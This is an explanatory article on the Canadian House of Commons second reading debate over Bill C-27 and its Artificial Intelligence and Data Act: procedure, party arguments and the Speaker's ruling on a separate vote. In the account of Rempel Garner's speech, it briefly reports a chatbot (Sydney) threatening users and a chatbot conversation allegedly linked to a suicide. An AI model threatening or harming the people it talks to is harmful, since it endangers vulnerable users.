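# The House of Commons second reading debate on Bill C-27 and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, November 2022 to April 2023

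## The bill, its AI part and the course of the debate

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian government bill that would have rewritten the country's private-sector privacy law and created its first general law on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). François-Philippe Champagne, the Liberal Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The House debated it at second reading on five days between 4 November 2022 and 20 April 2023, and sent it to committee on 24 April. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it never became law.

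In those five days, MPs debating AIDA argued mainly about how much of the act the government had left to write later and whether an AI law belonged in a privacy bill. Both arguments depend on details of the text and on what a vote at this stage means.

### What second reading decides

Every bill in the House of Commons goes through three readings. The first is a formality that gets the text printed. At second reading, members debate the bill and vote on it for the first time. According to the House's public guide, *Legislative Process*, this debate is about the bill's general scope and principle. Members cannot change the text at this stage. They can try to amend the motion for second reading, but only to postpone the reading for three or six months, to decline it for a stated reason, or to withdraw the bill and send its subject matter to a committee. Adopting any of these amendments ends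 the bill, according to *Stages in the Legislative Process*, a chapter of the House's procedure manual.

The detailed work comes afterwards, in committee, where members hear witnesses, go through the bill clause by clause and propose amendments. A committee can replace every clause, so that the bill it reports back is completely different in substance, but it cannot contradict the principle that the House has already approved.

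Parliamentarians traditionally treated second reading as a bill's most important stage. In 1968, a special committee of the House took the opposite view, holding that passing the second reading motion implied only preliminary consideration, with no commitment to the bill's final passage. On that view, a party can vote for a bill while promising major changes to it, and Liberal speakers on Bill C-27 relied heavily on this argument. When an opposition member complained about exemptions in the privacy parts, the Liberal Francesco Sorbara replied that there would be plenty of time in committee to strengthen the legislation.

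(There was another route. Since 1994 a minister has been able to send a bill to committee *before* second reading, and the committee can then alter its scope, since the House has not yet approved any principle. The government took the ordinary route with Bill C-27.)

### The privacy parts, and the bill before this one

Bill C-27 has 40 clauses in four parts, according to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's non-partisan guide for members (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). Members generally spoke of three parts because the fourth only sets out when the bill takes effect.

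Part 1 would enact the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which would replace the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) of 2000. Companies would still need consent by default to collect or use personal information, with a long list of exceptions. People would gain a right to have their data erased and a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made about them. The right to an explanation was a rule on AI, though it was not part of AIDA. The federal Privacy Commissioner would gain the power to issue orders and to recommend penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever was higher.

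Part 2 would create the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, with three to six members appointed by the government. It would hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions and impose the penalties the commissioner recommended.

Most of Bill C-27 was a second attempt. In November 2020 the government had introduced Bill C-11, which contained earlier versions of the privacy act and the tribunal act but had no AI part. It died without a second reading vote when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021. (In the English Hansard, the official record of debate, Champagne refers to the time after the 2020 act "was passed". That sentence is translated from French and is wrong.) By late 2022 the privacy parts had been public for two years and the Privacy Commissioner had published a long critique of the first version, while AIDA had been public for less than five months.

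The privacy parts of the bill also faced a deadline that AIDA did not. European companies can send personal data to Canada without extra safeguards because the European Commission decided in 2001 that PIPEDA protects it adequately. The Commission was due to review that decision by 2022, and this was the main reason Champagne gave the House for acting at once.

### AIDA as introduced

Clause 39 of the bill contained all of AIDA, which had 41 sections of its own. The act's stated purposes were to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems by setting common requirements for their design, development and use, and to prohibit conduct that might result in serious harm to individuals or their interests.

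The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered only the private sector. It did not apply to federal government institutions, or to any product or service under the direction of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency.

Most of the duties attached to "high-impact systems". A business responsible for an AI system, meaning one that designed it, developed it or made it available, would have to:

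- assess whether the system was high-impact, using criteria in the regulations (section 7);
- if it was, set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (section 8);
- monitor whether people were following those measures and whether they worked (section 9);
- keep records of the measures, and of its reasons for deciding that the system was or was not high-impact (section 10);
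- publish a plain-language description of what the system was for, what it produced and how the business was limiting the risks (section 11);
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm" (section 12).

The publishing duty also applied to businesses that only managed a system's operation. Section 6 imposed a separate duty on anyone who handled anonymized data for AI work, whatever the system's impact.

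The AI part of the bill relied heavily on two definitions. "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's financial loss. Damage to a community or an election would therefore count only if it involved an injury or loss to a particular person. "Biased output" meant a decision, recommendation, prediction or piece of content that treated a person worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The definition excluded systems whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's existing disadvantage.

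The minister would enforce all this by order. The minister could demand a company's records. If there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken one of its duties, the minister could require an audit at the company's expense, and could then order the company to fix what the audit found. The minister could order a system stopped altogether only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could file any of these orders in the Federal Court, which would make them enforceable as orders of that court.

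Sorbara gave the fullest Liberal account of AIDA on 28 November, in a speech reproduced in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. The speech mostly matches the Library's summary but differs on the regulator. Sorbara said the act "creates a position of artificial intelligence and data commissioner", with a dedicated structure and budget. Under section 33, as Charland and colleagues describe it, the minister may, but need not, designate a senior official as commissioner, and may delegate to that official any of the minister's powers except making regulations. Any commissioner would therefore be the minister's delegate, whereas the Privacy Commissioner can make decisions and issue orders under powers that come directly from the privacy act.

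The criminal law came in at two levels. Breaking any of the duties in sections 6 to 12 was an offence, as was obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor, though a company could defend itself by showing due diligence. Above these sat three general offences:

- possessing personal information for use in an AI system, knowing or believing that it came from a crime;
- making a system available without lawful excuse, knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that, where the harm then happened;
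- making a system available with the aim of defrauding the public and inflicting a substantial economic loss on someone, where the loss then happened.

The maximum penalties depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, or by summary conviction.

| | Breach of duties, or obstruction | General offences |
|---|---|---|
| Company, on indictment | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue | $25 million or 5% |
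| Company, on summary conviction | $5 million or 2% | $20 million or 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | Fine at the court's discretion | Fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
| Individual, on summary conviction | Fine of up to $50,000 | Fine of up to $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

(For companies the limit is the greater of the two amounts.)

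### What the act left to regulations

Regulations are detailed rules that the government makes under a power in an act, without a further vote on a bill. AIDA relied on them at almost every step, and its central term, "high-impact system", was defined by regulations that did not exist. Elizabeth May of the Green Party read the definition to the House on 7 March 2023, quoting it as a system that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations" (openparliament.ca).

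The act did not define "material harm", which determined when a company had to report, and left the definition to regulations. It did not define "serious harm" either, and there is no mention in the Library's paper of a future regulation to define it. Regulations would also set the form of the records, the timing of the public descriptions, the qualifications of auditors and which further government bodies were exempt. The act provided for administrative penalties as a quicker alternative to prosecution, but regulations would set which breaches they applied to and how large they were. Cabinet would make most of these rules and choose when any part of the act took effect. The minister alone would make some of the procedural rules.

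Champagne presented this as intentional. In his speech opening the debate on 4 November, he promised "clear, bright lines right now" around the most harmful conduct, with room for the regulations to evolve (House of Commons, 2022). That is a fair description of the bill. The general offences covered any AI system and would have taken effect as soon as they came into force, while the high-impact duties would not have applied to any system until cabinet wrote the criteria.

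Like AIDA, the European Union's proposed AI Act of 2021 sorted systems by risk, but it prohibited some of them outright. On 7 March, Liberal member Chandra Arya read out an analysis that called AIDA "far less prescriptive" (openparliament.ca). The parties disagreed about whether this was a strength or a weakness of the bill.

### The parties and the calendar

The Liberals governed without a majority. The general election of September 2021 had given them 160 of the 338 seats, against 119 for the Conservatives, 32 for the Bloc Québécois, 25 for the New Democratic Party (NDP) and 2 for the Greens. Vacancies and departures changed those numbers slightly before April 2023, but the Liberals still needed another party's support to pass legislation.

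In March 2022 the Liberals had signed an agreement with the NDP to last until June 2025. The NDP would support the government on confidence and budgetary matters, which kept it in office (Prime Minister of Canada, *Delivering for Canadians Now*, 2022). Reevely (2022) pointed out in *NDP pledges to back Liberals to 2025*, on the day of the announcement, that the Liberals still had to find separate support for other legislation from the NDP, the Conservatives or the Bloc. Bill C-27 was neither a confidence nor a budgetary matter, so it needed this separate support. Any one of the three parties could provide enough votes to pass it, so all three would have to oppose the bill to defeat it.

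The Parliament of Canada's official page for the bill, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, lists the sittings and each party's lead speech. Champagne opened the debate on Friday 4 November 2022, and Ryan Williams replied for the Conservatives and René Villemure for the Bloc. Most of Champagne's speech was about privacy, particularly children's data. Five members then questioned the minister about privacy as a human right, the tribunal, the committee stage, European standards and the exemption for political parties, but none asked about AIDA. Champagne asked the House three times to move the bill along as a Christmas present to the country or its children.

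The second day of debate was 28 November. Brian Masse led for the NDP, and the Speaker ruled on that party's request for a separate vote on AIDA. The bill was then off the House's agenda for more than three months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that gap, on 30 November, so members who spoke in 2023 were addressing a rather different public from those who spoke in 2022. Debate resumed on 7 March 2023 and continued on 28 March and 20 April. On 24 April the House approved the bill at second reading in two votes and referred it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, four months after Champagne's Christmas target.

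## What each party said about the AI Act

Speakers from all five parties accepted that Canada should legislate on artificial intelligence. They described AIDA similarly, as a framework whose detailed rules would come later. They disagreed about whether the House should approve the framework before those rules were written, and about who should write and enforce them.

### The Liberal case

Champagne's argument for AIDA was mostly about trust. On 4 November he told the House of Commons that AI could help diagnose disease and find treatments but could also do harm, and that making companies answer for their systems would help the public trust them. He said the AI part came about because, after the government's first privacy bill in 2020, many people had said that the law should deal with the growing role of algorithms, even beyond their use of personal information.

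On 28 November, the Liberal MP Sorbara raised the concern that AI systems learn from past data and may therefore repeat past discrimination against minorities in banking, housing and health care, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This is probably the best reason for having an AI law. A company could discriminate in this way while handling everyone's personal information lawfully, so a privacy law would not necessarily prevent it. Mark Gerretsen, another Liberal, told the House that people might not find out about a biased system until well after it had affected them. If so, a law that relies on complaints will miss many cases, and it makes sense to put duties on companies in advance.

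Ya'ara Saks made a trade argument for AIDA. On 28 November, she said Canada needed a common standard because AI systems operate across provincial and national borders. The European Union was preparing rules for every system in its market, she said, and AIDA's risk-based approach would "ensure interoperability with the EU" and keep that market open to Canadian companies, with flexible ways for smaller businesses to comply (openparliament.ca). She added that acting early would put Canada at the forefront of international regulation.

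The European argument was weaker for AIDA than for the bill's privacy parts. Only the privacy parts faced an EU deadline, and the EU's own AI Act was still a proposal throughout the debate.

On 7 March, Chandra Arya relied largely on an article by Maggie Arai, a policy researcher at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. In the passage he read to the House, as recorded on openparliament.ca, Arai called the bill "an exciting step forward" but thought parts of it needed input from researchers who understood the technology. She also noted that the draft left a lot of room for provincial AI laws, which is somewhat at odds with Saks's common standard.

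### What the opposition parties objected to

Rick Perkins gave one of the harshest Conservative speeches on 28 November. He called AIDA "a rushed bolt-on bill" that would drive all work on AI out of Canada. He said developers and university researchers would face huge fines and prison for breaking rules that nobody had written, so they would go to countries with clearer laws. His concern had some merit, but he overstated it. A company could not break the high-impact duties, or be prosecuted for doing so, until regulations defined a high-impact system. The more plausible harm was uncertainty for anyone deciding in 2022 where to build a product.

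Other Conservatives complained about what AIDA left out, and their main example was facial recognition. Ryan Williams, who had sat on the House's ethics committee when it studied the technology, told the House on 4 November that it misidentified Black women 38% of the time. On 28 November, James Bezan listed the committee's recommendations: a federal moratorium on facial recognition, a ban on companies scraping Canadians' pictures from the internet, and a public register of AI tools. None of these was in the bill. Bezan's main case was Clearview AI, an American company that had built a search tool from pictures it collected on social media. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, had used the tool, and the Privacy Commissioner had found that use unlawful.

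The government gave a partial answer in March 2023, when Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, published a companion document explaining how it expected AIDA to work. The department was interested in biometric systems, among others, a category that includes facial recognition. A private company's facial recognition tool would therefore have been a likely candidate for the high-impact rules, but the RCMP's use of one would have been exempt because AIDA did not cover federal institutions. Dan Albas had complained about this exemption on 28 November, saying that the government would hold companies accountable for "serious harm", which it had not defined, while giving itself "the ultimate loophole" (the exchange is on openparliament.ca). The next Liberal speaker, Majid Jowhari, called AIDA the most crucial part of the bill but did not respond to the point.

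René Villemure of the Bloc made a calmer and, on the whole, better case on 4 November. He said AIDA was "more of a draft than a law", because the government had worked out how to enforce the act but not what it wanted companies to do. Apart from a few generalities, he said, the act relied on self-regulation and the industry's good faith, which was "not the first thing I would count on".

Good faith would matter most at the first step, when each business decided for itself whether its system was high-impact. A company that wrongly decided its system was not would escape most of the other duties until somebody checked its records. The minister could order audits, and Arya later read out a law firm's warning about "serious penalties for non-compliance".

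Villemure also warned that AI could rebuild a person's profile from anonymous data, and said that neither the privacy parts of the bill nor the AI part dealt with this. He was not quite right, because section 6 of AIDA put a duty on businesses that handled anonymized data, though here too the details would come in regulations. Bloc MPs did not entirely agree about AIDA. On 28 November, Luc Desilets called it "an important step forward" in a murky field.

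Brian Masse, who led for the NDP, spent most of his speech on privacy. He credited Champagne with bringing AI to Parliament, but pointed out that the House had never dealt with the subject before, while the privacy parts of the bill had at least had some discussion as Bill C-11. He told the House that Google and other large technology firms had tripled their lobbying under this government, and he thought the bill leaned towards business. Masse wanted people to have the same rights online as in the physical world, and had earlier proposed a digital bill of rights. AIDA would instead have imposed duties on businesses and given powers to the minister, without giving individuals rights of their own.

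Elizabeth May of the Greens was more worried about democracy. On 28 November she brought up Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested personal data for political campaigns, and its part in the Brexit referendum. She said it would take time to learn how to spot the ways AI could affect democracy. AIDA's definition of harm left out damage to an election as such, though she did not mention this gap. May wanted the committee to question AI experts at length. She thought that the usual panels of three or four witnesses lost too much, and that going too fast would have unintended consequences. She still said she would vote to send the bill to committee.

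### Rempel Garner and ChatGPT

Those opposition speeches all came before the release of ChatGPT. On 20 April 2023, the last day of debate, Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner argued that the release had made AIDA obsolete. Her speech is in *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*.

She had first tried ChatGPT the day after it came out and immediately wondered what the government would do about it. Nearly five months later, she still saw no clear answer. Reading AIDA now, she said, was like reading a bill to regulate "scribes and calligraphers" just after the arrival of the printing press. Both the technology and the number of people using it probably went far beyond what the drafters had imagined. Since then, Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had made headlines for threatening users, a man had allegedly killed himself after talking to a chatbot, and anyone could now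 make convincing fake videos. She added that experts were arguing that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses humans at understanding and learning, would arrive sooner. Parliament, she said, had mentioned all this only a handful of times.

She concluded that the government should shelve AIDA and rethink its approach in public, with industry and civil society. Besides citing the bill's age, she argued that AIDA moved decisions from Parliament to a few regulators behind closed doors, when changes this large needed open debate. She also argued that it concentrated on punishment and included little about Canada's place in an AI-driven economy, and that its final regulations were years away.

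In its place she proposed that Parliament first educate itself. She and Senator Colin Deacon were starting a working group open to members of all parties in both chambers, and she wanted committees to study the subject as well. Parliament would then agree on principles and direct the government to follow them. She had several in mind:

- Countries should coordinate. She cited a proposal by the AI experts Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international agency for AI, like the one for civil aviation.
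- Research should continue while governments checked safety before wide release, as they do with drugs. She and Marcus had suggested in February that governments could pause the deployment of new AI while they set up such a process.
- Government should help with alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue its intended goals, because companies were racing to release products and would not regulate themselves.
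- Workers would need new skills, and the law would have to settle questions about who owned the data that went into AI models and what came out of them.
- Regulation should be quick and flexible, with experts in charge, because rigid definitions would soon be out of date.

She ended with a longer-term question that AIDA did not address. She said governments assume that humans are the most intelligent beings around, and their rules for fire, for example, govern what people may do with it. She asked how a government would respond if people made fire sentient and let it decide for itself what to burn.

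Rob Oliphant, a Liberal, asked her whether there was a way to govern AI well and use it for good. She replied that she had no malice toward AIDA, but that it came from an earlier time and the government should take it out of the bill and rethink it. When Villemure asked about the data behind ChatGPT, she called the situation "the Wild West" and said again that international rules were needed. She told Don Davies of the NDP that the bill should not go to committee.

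Rempel Garner's speech explains how much had changed better than it explains why AIDA could not cope with the change. By Perkins's own account, the act's definition of AI covered systems that use neural networks, as ChatGPT does. Cabinet could have brought chatbots under the high-impact rules by regulation, without reopening the act. Her warning about rigid definitions also closely resembles the Liberal argument for leaving definitions to regulations. Her real disagreement with the government was over Parliament's role. She wanted flexibility under Parliament's direction, whereas AIDA gave that flexibility to cabinet.

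She and Perkins both wanted AIDA scrapped, though he feared that it would drive the industry away and she was willing to consider pausing the industry's releases.

### Detail in the act or in regulations

Perkins stated the principle most strictly, saying that neither the minister nor cabinet should get regulatory power over anything the law itself does not define. Champagne answered that the act was meant to "grow and evolve over time", with civil society and industry helping to shape the regulations. Sorbara made the same argument and added that Canada could then respond to changes in other countries' rules.

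The companion document partly filled the gap by listing factors for deciding whether a system was high-impact, such as the severity of the possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. Besides biometrics, its examples included systems that screen people for jobs or services, systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety.

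This was a useful answer to the charge that the government did not know what it wanted to regulate. It did not answer Perkins's objection, because the document had no legal force and a later cabinet could have chosen quite different criteria. Since the government could publish a list of factors in March 2023, it is also hard to see why it could not have put at least a general version in the bill and left the particular systems to regulations.

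### The minister as regulator

Williams complained on 4 November that AIDA provided "no independent and expert regulator", and that the minister, or an official the minister chose, would make the decisions. On 28 November Cathay Wagantall said that Parliament, independent experts and watchdogs should be central to making and enforcing the rules. Perkins went furthest, saying that the minister could make law, investigate, determine guilt and impose penalties without going to anyone else.

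Some of this criticism was wrong. Perkins and Wagantall both said that the minister alone would make the regulations, but cabinet would have made most of them. The courts would have decided guilt. The main complaint holds up, though, because one minister would have been responsible for enforcement and nothing in the act guaranteed a body independent of that minister.

Liberal members pointed to the AI and data commissioner in response. Andy Fillmore, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, said that the act would create the post and that the commissioner would support the minister and help businesses comply. Asked about enforcement, he added that the commissioner would have the power to impose monetary penalties, according to openparliament.ca. Under the bill, however, the minister would decide whether to create the post and whether to give it that power. The better defence, in the companion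 document, was that a commissioner would keep regulation separate from the department's other work and build up expertise.

The minister responsible for helping the AI industry grow would also have regulated it, which was a conflict of interest. In his speech, Sorbara highlighted $443.8 million in proposed federal funding for AI over ten years. A commissioner who answered to the same minister would not have removed the conflict.

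### Legislating early or consulting first

Williams and Wagantall said consultation on AIDA had begun only in June 2022, the month the government introduced the bill. Liberal speakers described earlier consultations on other subjects. Sorbara mentioned feedback on digital media and on modernizing the privacy law, and a survey for Champagne's department in which Canadians worried most about job losses, AI replacing humans, privacy, malfunctions and bias. These could show that people wanted something done about AI, but not what they thought of AIDA, which did not yet exist.

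The government also replied that consultation would follow, first in committee and then on the regulations. Gerretsen argued that technological change would only speed up and that Parliament should not have to catch up later. Perkins called consulting on regulations after the act had passed "too little, too late".

Both sides could find support in the companion document. It allowed at least two years after the bill passed for consulting on and writing the first regulations, so AIDA would not take effect before 2025. That left a lot of time to hear from people before any company had to comply, but it also bore out Rempel Garner's complaint about the pace and weakened the case for hurrying the bill through second reading. More importantly, people consulted in those two years would have been advising cabinet on rules that the House would never vote on, while members who wanted consultation first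 wanted its results in the bill.

### The objections to the privacy parts

Much of the debate was about the bill's privacy parts rather than AIDA. Critics had three main complaints. The first was that the bill did not recognize privacy as a fundamental right. Champagne replied that the preamble covered this, but Perkins wanted it in the purpose clause too, where it would carry more legal weight. The second was an exception that let a company use personal information without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the harm to the person. Williams objected that companies would judge this for themselves. Brenda Shanahan defended the exception with the example of street-mapping apps, which could not get consent from every resident of a city, and Fillmore noted that companies could not use it to influence people's behaviour. The third was the new tribunal. Conservatives said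 it would slow down cases and weaken the Privacy Commissioner, and Rachel Blaney of the NDP feared that a government could use its appointees to overturn rulings it disliked. Champagne called such tribunals common in Canada and a matter of procedural fairness. These objections were enough for a member to oppose the bill without having any view on AI. Bezan, for example, announced on 28 November that he would vote against it, chiefly because he thought it did not do enough to protect Canadians' privacy.

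## The dispute over separating the AI Act from the privacy parts

A member who supported the privacy parts of Bill C-27 but opposed AIDA would normally have had to cast a single vote on both. Members of every opposition party complained about how much the government had put into one bill, and many wanted to "separate" or "split" it, though they meant different things by this. The Speaker, Anthony Rota, had the power to grant only one of these requests, a separate vote on AIDA, and he granted it on 28 November 2022.

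### What members asked for

Splitting a bill turns it into two or more bills that Parliament studies and decides on separately. Dividing the vote is a much smaller step. The bill remains whole and has one debate, but the House votes separately on parts of it, and one committee studies whatever passes.

Ryan Williams told the House on 4 November that the AI part "needs to be split into its own bill", according to the House of Commons record. Later that day he suggested consulting much more widely and perhaps scrapping that part until it was ready.

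René Villemure spoke next and made the fullest early case for a split. He accepted that the privacy parts and AIDA were logically linked, but said that they had different objectives and that the House could study them separately. His main argument was that AIDA was unfinished and that the government should do with it what he said it had done with Bill C-11, the first privacy bill, which was to take in the criticism, let the bill die and come back with a better one. (Bill C-11 had in fact died because of an election.) But if the government redrafted AIDA while it was still inside Bill C-27, privacy reform would have to wait too, and a European review of Canada's privacy law was due the next year. He therefore proposed keeping Bill C-27 for personal information and the tribunal, and moving AI to a "C-27 B".

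This was a good argument because it started from the government's own reason for hurrying. It held only if AIDA needed redrafting rather than amendments in committee, which the government did not accept. A second bill would also have needed its own debate and committee study, and the government, lacking a majority, would have had to find votes for it separately. Villemure said in the same speech that the Bloc would support Bill C-27 at second reading and did not make the split a condition, so the government could reject his advice without losing the Bloc's votes.

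The NDP also thought AIDA should be a separate bill, but had asked the Speaker only for a separate vote. Opening the debate on 28 November, the NDP's Brian Masse said that the two privacy parts had enough in common to go together and that the AI part "should be entirely separate". He called the separate vote "a fairly reasonable compromise", according to the House of Commons transcript, and said members might reach one decision on the privacy parts and another on AIDA. He knew that one committee would still study the whole bill.

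Conservative MP Rick Perkins said the same day that AIDA should be removed from the bill, and that without a separate vote it was reason enough to defeat the whole bill. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc objected, in the exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, that the Conservatives simply wanted to keep the bill out of committee. He suggested, without offering evidence, that they might be under the influence of big corporations that would rather have no rules than imperfect ones. Perkins replied that he objected to the privacy parts because they favoured business over individuals.

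In an answer recorded in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), James Bezan, another Conservative, raised two more options. The House could split the bill three ways and use other committees, with public safety studying policing and the ethics committee studying AI. This would have given AIDA closer study. Members could also "defeat the bill at second reading" and send the government away to consult more broadly, which would have ended the privacy reform along with AIDA.

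Elizabeth May made a more modest request, asking the industry committee to hear witnesses on AIDA separately because panels that mixed AI experts with privacy experts would dilute the evidence. This needed no ruling or new bill, since committees run their own proceedings, as she pointed out in her speech (openparliament.ca). Alternatively, she suggested, the committee could ask the government to send AIDA to a different committee. By 7 March 2023 she was closer to wanting a split, and asked a Conservative speaker whether his party would agree to one so that members could examine the parts separately.

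Liberal members said little in favour of keeping the parts together. Mark Gerretsen acknowledged on 28 November that AIDA's place in the bill was more controversial than that of the other parts. In March, Chandra Arya explained, in a reply on openparliament.ca, that the government had used one bill because AI "permeates almost everything else it touches". AI may be that pervasive, but the same argument would equally support attaching AIDA to a transport or health bill.

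### Standing Order 69.1

The House adopted Standing Order 69.1 in June 2017. Before that, the Speaker could divide the vote on a complicated motion, but not on a bill. In the 1964 flag debate, for example, the Speaker split one motion into two questions, one on a new Canadian flag and one on continued use of the Union Jack.

The rule applies to a government bill that repeals, amends or enacts more than one act, and that either has no "common element" connecting its provisions or links unrelated matters. The Speaker may then group the clauses by theme and have the House vote on each group separately, at second reading and again at third. The House still holds a single debate at each stage.

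Bill C-27 would have enacted three acts, so it met the first condition. Whether it met the second depended on what counted as a common element, and Geoff Regan, the first Speaker to apply the rule, had suggested two different answers.

Regan's first ruling, in November 2017, concerned a bill on the segregation of prisoners and early parole. He refused to divide the vote because both subjects concerned the treatment of inmates and came under the same act. He also explained, in the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015 - 2019*, that even when he allowed several votes, "there remains only one bill". Dividing the bill itself required a motion adopted by the House or an instruction to a committee.

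His ruling of 1 March 2018 mattered more for AIDA. It concerned Bill C-69, which created one system for assessing the impact of projects and another for regulating energy, and also changed the law on navigable waters. Regan agreed that all three parts were about environmental protection, but did not think this was enough to justify a single vote. He drew on a Quebec procedure manual that distinguishes a bill's principle from the field it belongs to. Almost every bill has a field, so if a shared field were enough to justify a single vote, the Speaker could hardly ever divide one.

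He then looked at how far the parts depended on each other, as the House of Commons' *The Legislative Process / Form of Bills* sets out. The first two parts referred repeatedly to each other's agencies and procedures, so he kept them in one vote. The energy part referred to the navigation changes in places, but he did not find the two deeply intertwined. Members could correct those references by amendment if the House rejected the navigation part, so he gave navigation its own vote.

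### The point of order and the government's reply

Peter Julian, the NDP's House leader, raised the matter on 22 November 2022 as a point of order, which asks the Speaker to rule on procedure. He did not dispute the link between the two privacy parts, which both came from Bill C-11. AIDA was new, and he read out the purpose clauses to show how it differed. The privacy act's purpose was to protect personal information, while AIDA's was to regulate trade in AI systems and prohibit harmful conduct. Julian cited Regan's 2018 ruling to argue that a connection with digital technology was not enough.

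In his speech on openparliament.ca, he called AI "its own beast in a way" and said members should study it separately, but the rule he was using could not be used to get a separate study.

Andrew Scheer, the Conservative House leader, supported him the same day with more detailed evidence. Scheer had looked for cross-references because Regan had treated them as the sign of a real connection. AIDA did not mention the tribunal act and referred to the privacy act only once, to borrow its definition of "personal information".

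He also argued that a narrow reading so soon after the rule was adopted would defeat its purpose, because precedents in the House tend to become fixed. In the statement on openparliament.ca, he said that governments had put more and more subjects into single bills over several Parliaments. The House had wanted members to be able to support some parts of a bill and oppose others, and to show their constituents which were which.

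Perkins added that AIDA gave its powers to the minister and had no connection with the Privacy Commissioner or the tribunal. This was probably the best evidence of the three, because it showed that different officials would run the two systems.

Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, replied on 23 November. He made three points, according to openparliament.ca (2022):

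- Privacy was "a unifying theme" of all three parts, which together were meant to give Canadians confidence in how companies used their personal information.
- The privacy act covered automated decisions about individuals, but privacy law could do only so much about AI. The government had therefore written AIDA to deal with wider effects, such as bias based on race or gender, from the design stage onward.
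- If Parliament considered the privacy parts without taking AI into account, it would have "an incomplete picture" of how companies used personal information.

He welcomed close study of AIDA, but asked for a single vote on the whole bill.

### The ruling of 28 November

Rota gave his ruling that Monday afternoon, partway through the second day of debate. According to the text on openparliament.ca, he agreed with Lamoureux that the three parts shared a broad theme, the use and protection of personal information, but he found that only the two privacy parts were closely related. AIDA had a single cross-reference to the rest of the bill, and he saw no clear link apart from the theme of privacy. He quoted Regan's 2018 ruling and ordered a separate vote on AIDA.

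The government's best argument, which Lamoureux did not spell out, was that the rule applies where there is no "common element". Rota had just said that the three parts shared a theme, so on a literal reading he could have refused the request, much as Regan had in 2017. But Regan's 2018 ruling had already rejected that reading, even though the navigation part of Bill C-69 had more links to the rest of its bill than AIDA had to the rest of Bill C-27. Lamoureux had argued for the government in 2018 too, also on the basis of a common theme.

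His second point weakened his argument, because if privacy law could not address every concern about AI, then AIDA had a different purpose from the privacy act. AIDA's definition of harm, which left out loss of privacy, also suggests this.

The point of order proposed that members vote twice. They would still debate the three parts together, and the same committee would study them together. Lamoureux's objection about an "incomplete picture" therefore did not address the request, since members could consider everything he wanted them to consider before voting.

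The laws overlapped somewhat: the privacy act had a rule on automated decisions, and AIDA had an offence involving stolen personal information. Anyone deciding on one therefore had good reason to read the other. Still, each could have worked without the other after a fix to a definition, and the number of cross-references was a reasonable measure of that independence. A later Speaker addressed the issue more explicitly in June 2025, when dividing the vote on Bill C-5, which combined a law on internal trade with one on major projects. The Speaker noted that the purpose of each part "could quite easily be achieved separately", as openparliament.ca reports.

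### Two votes on one bill

Under the ruling, the House would vote first on parts 1 and 2 and then on part 3 (AIDA). If it rejected any part, Rota would order a reprint of the bill for the committee. Regan had announced this practice in 2017 so that a committee would know exactly what the House had sent it.

Separate votes let members reject AIDA without losing privacy reform, or the reverse. But they did not solve the problem that Villemure had raised. A member who thought AIDA was worth having but unfinished could only vote to reject it or to send it on as it was, because there was no way to hold it back for redrafting while the privacy parts went ahead. Both votes later passed, and everything went to the industry committee as one bill.

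The ruling applied only to second reading. The rule also allows a divided vote at third reading, but Bill C-27 never reached that stage.

Some members were confused about the ruling. That afternoon Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc asked Andy Fillmore, the minister's parliamentary secretary, what would follow from dividing the bill in two. Before Fillmore could answer, Alexandra Mendès, who was in the chair, corrected Lemire, saying that the bill "has not been divided" and that only the vote would be separate. Fillmore then said that the government would work out what the ruling meant, but that the ruling did not change the bill's content or the need to update the law.

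Cathay Wagantall was a few minutes into her speech when the House broke off for other business, and she resumed it just after the ruling. She welcomed the separate vote but still asked the Liberals to "commit today to splitting this bill up". If they did, she said, the Conservatives would look to improve the legislation at committee. The offer was vague, since she did not promise any votes. Lamoureux, who spoke next, did not take it up. According to openparliament.ca, he asked where her party stood on the bill, whether she had amendments in mind, and whether it would not be nice to pass second reading before the end of the year.

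By 20 April 2023, the last day of debate, at least one of her colleagues no longer thought a committee could fix the bill. Michael Cooper said, in an answer recorded on openparliament.ca, that a committee could have dealt with a few amendments, but that the bill was too flawed to support even in principle.

Replying to Bezan's idea of using several committees, Masse pointed to the limits of the ruling: "We are stuck with having a separate vote on artificial intelligence." He said that only the government could split the bill for separate studies, and that doing so might help the Liberals move it faster (openparliament.ca). Bezan agreed that smaller bills would be better but still thought that "a couple of committees" would receive this one, though the motion before the House named only the industry committee.

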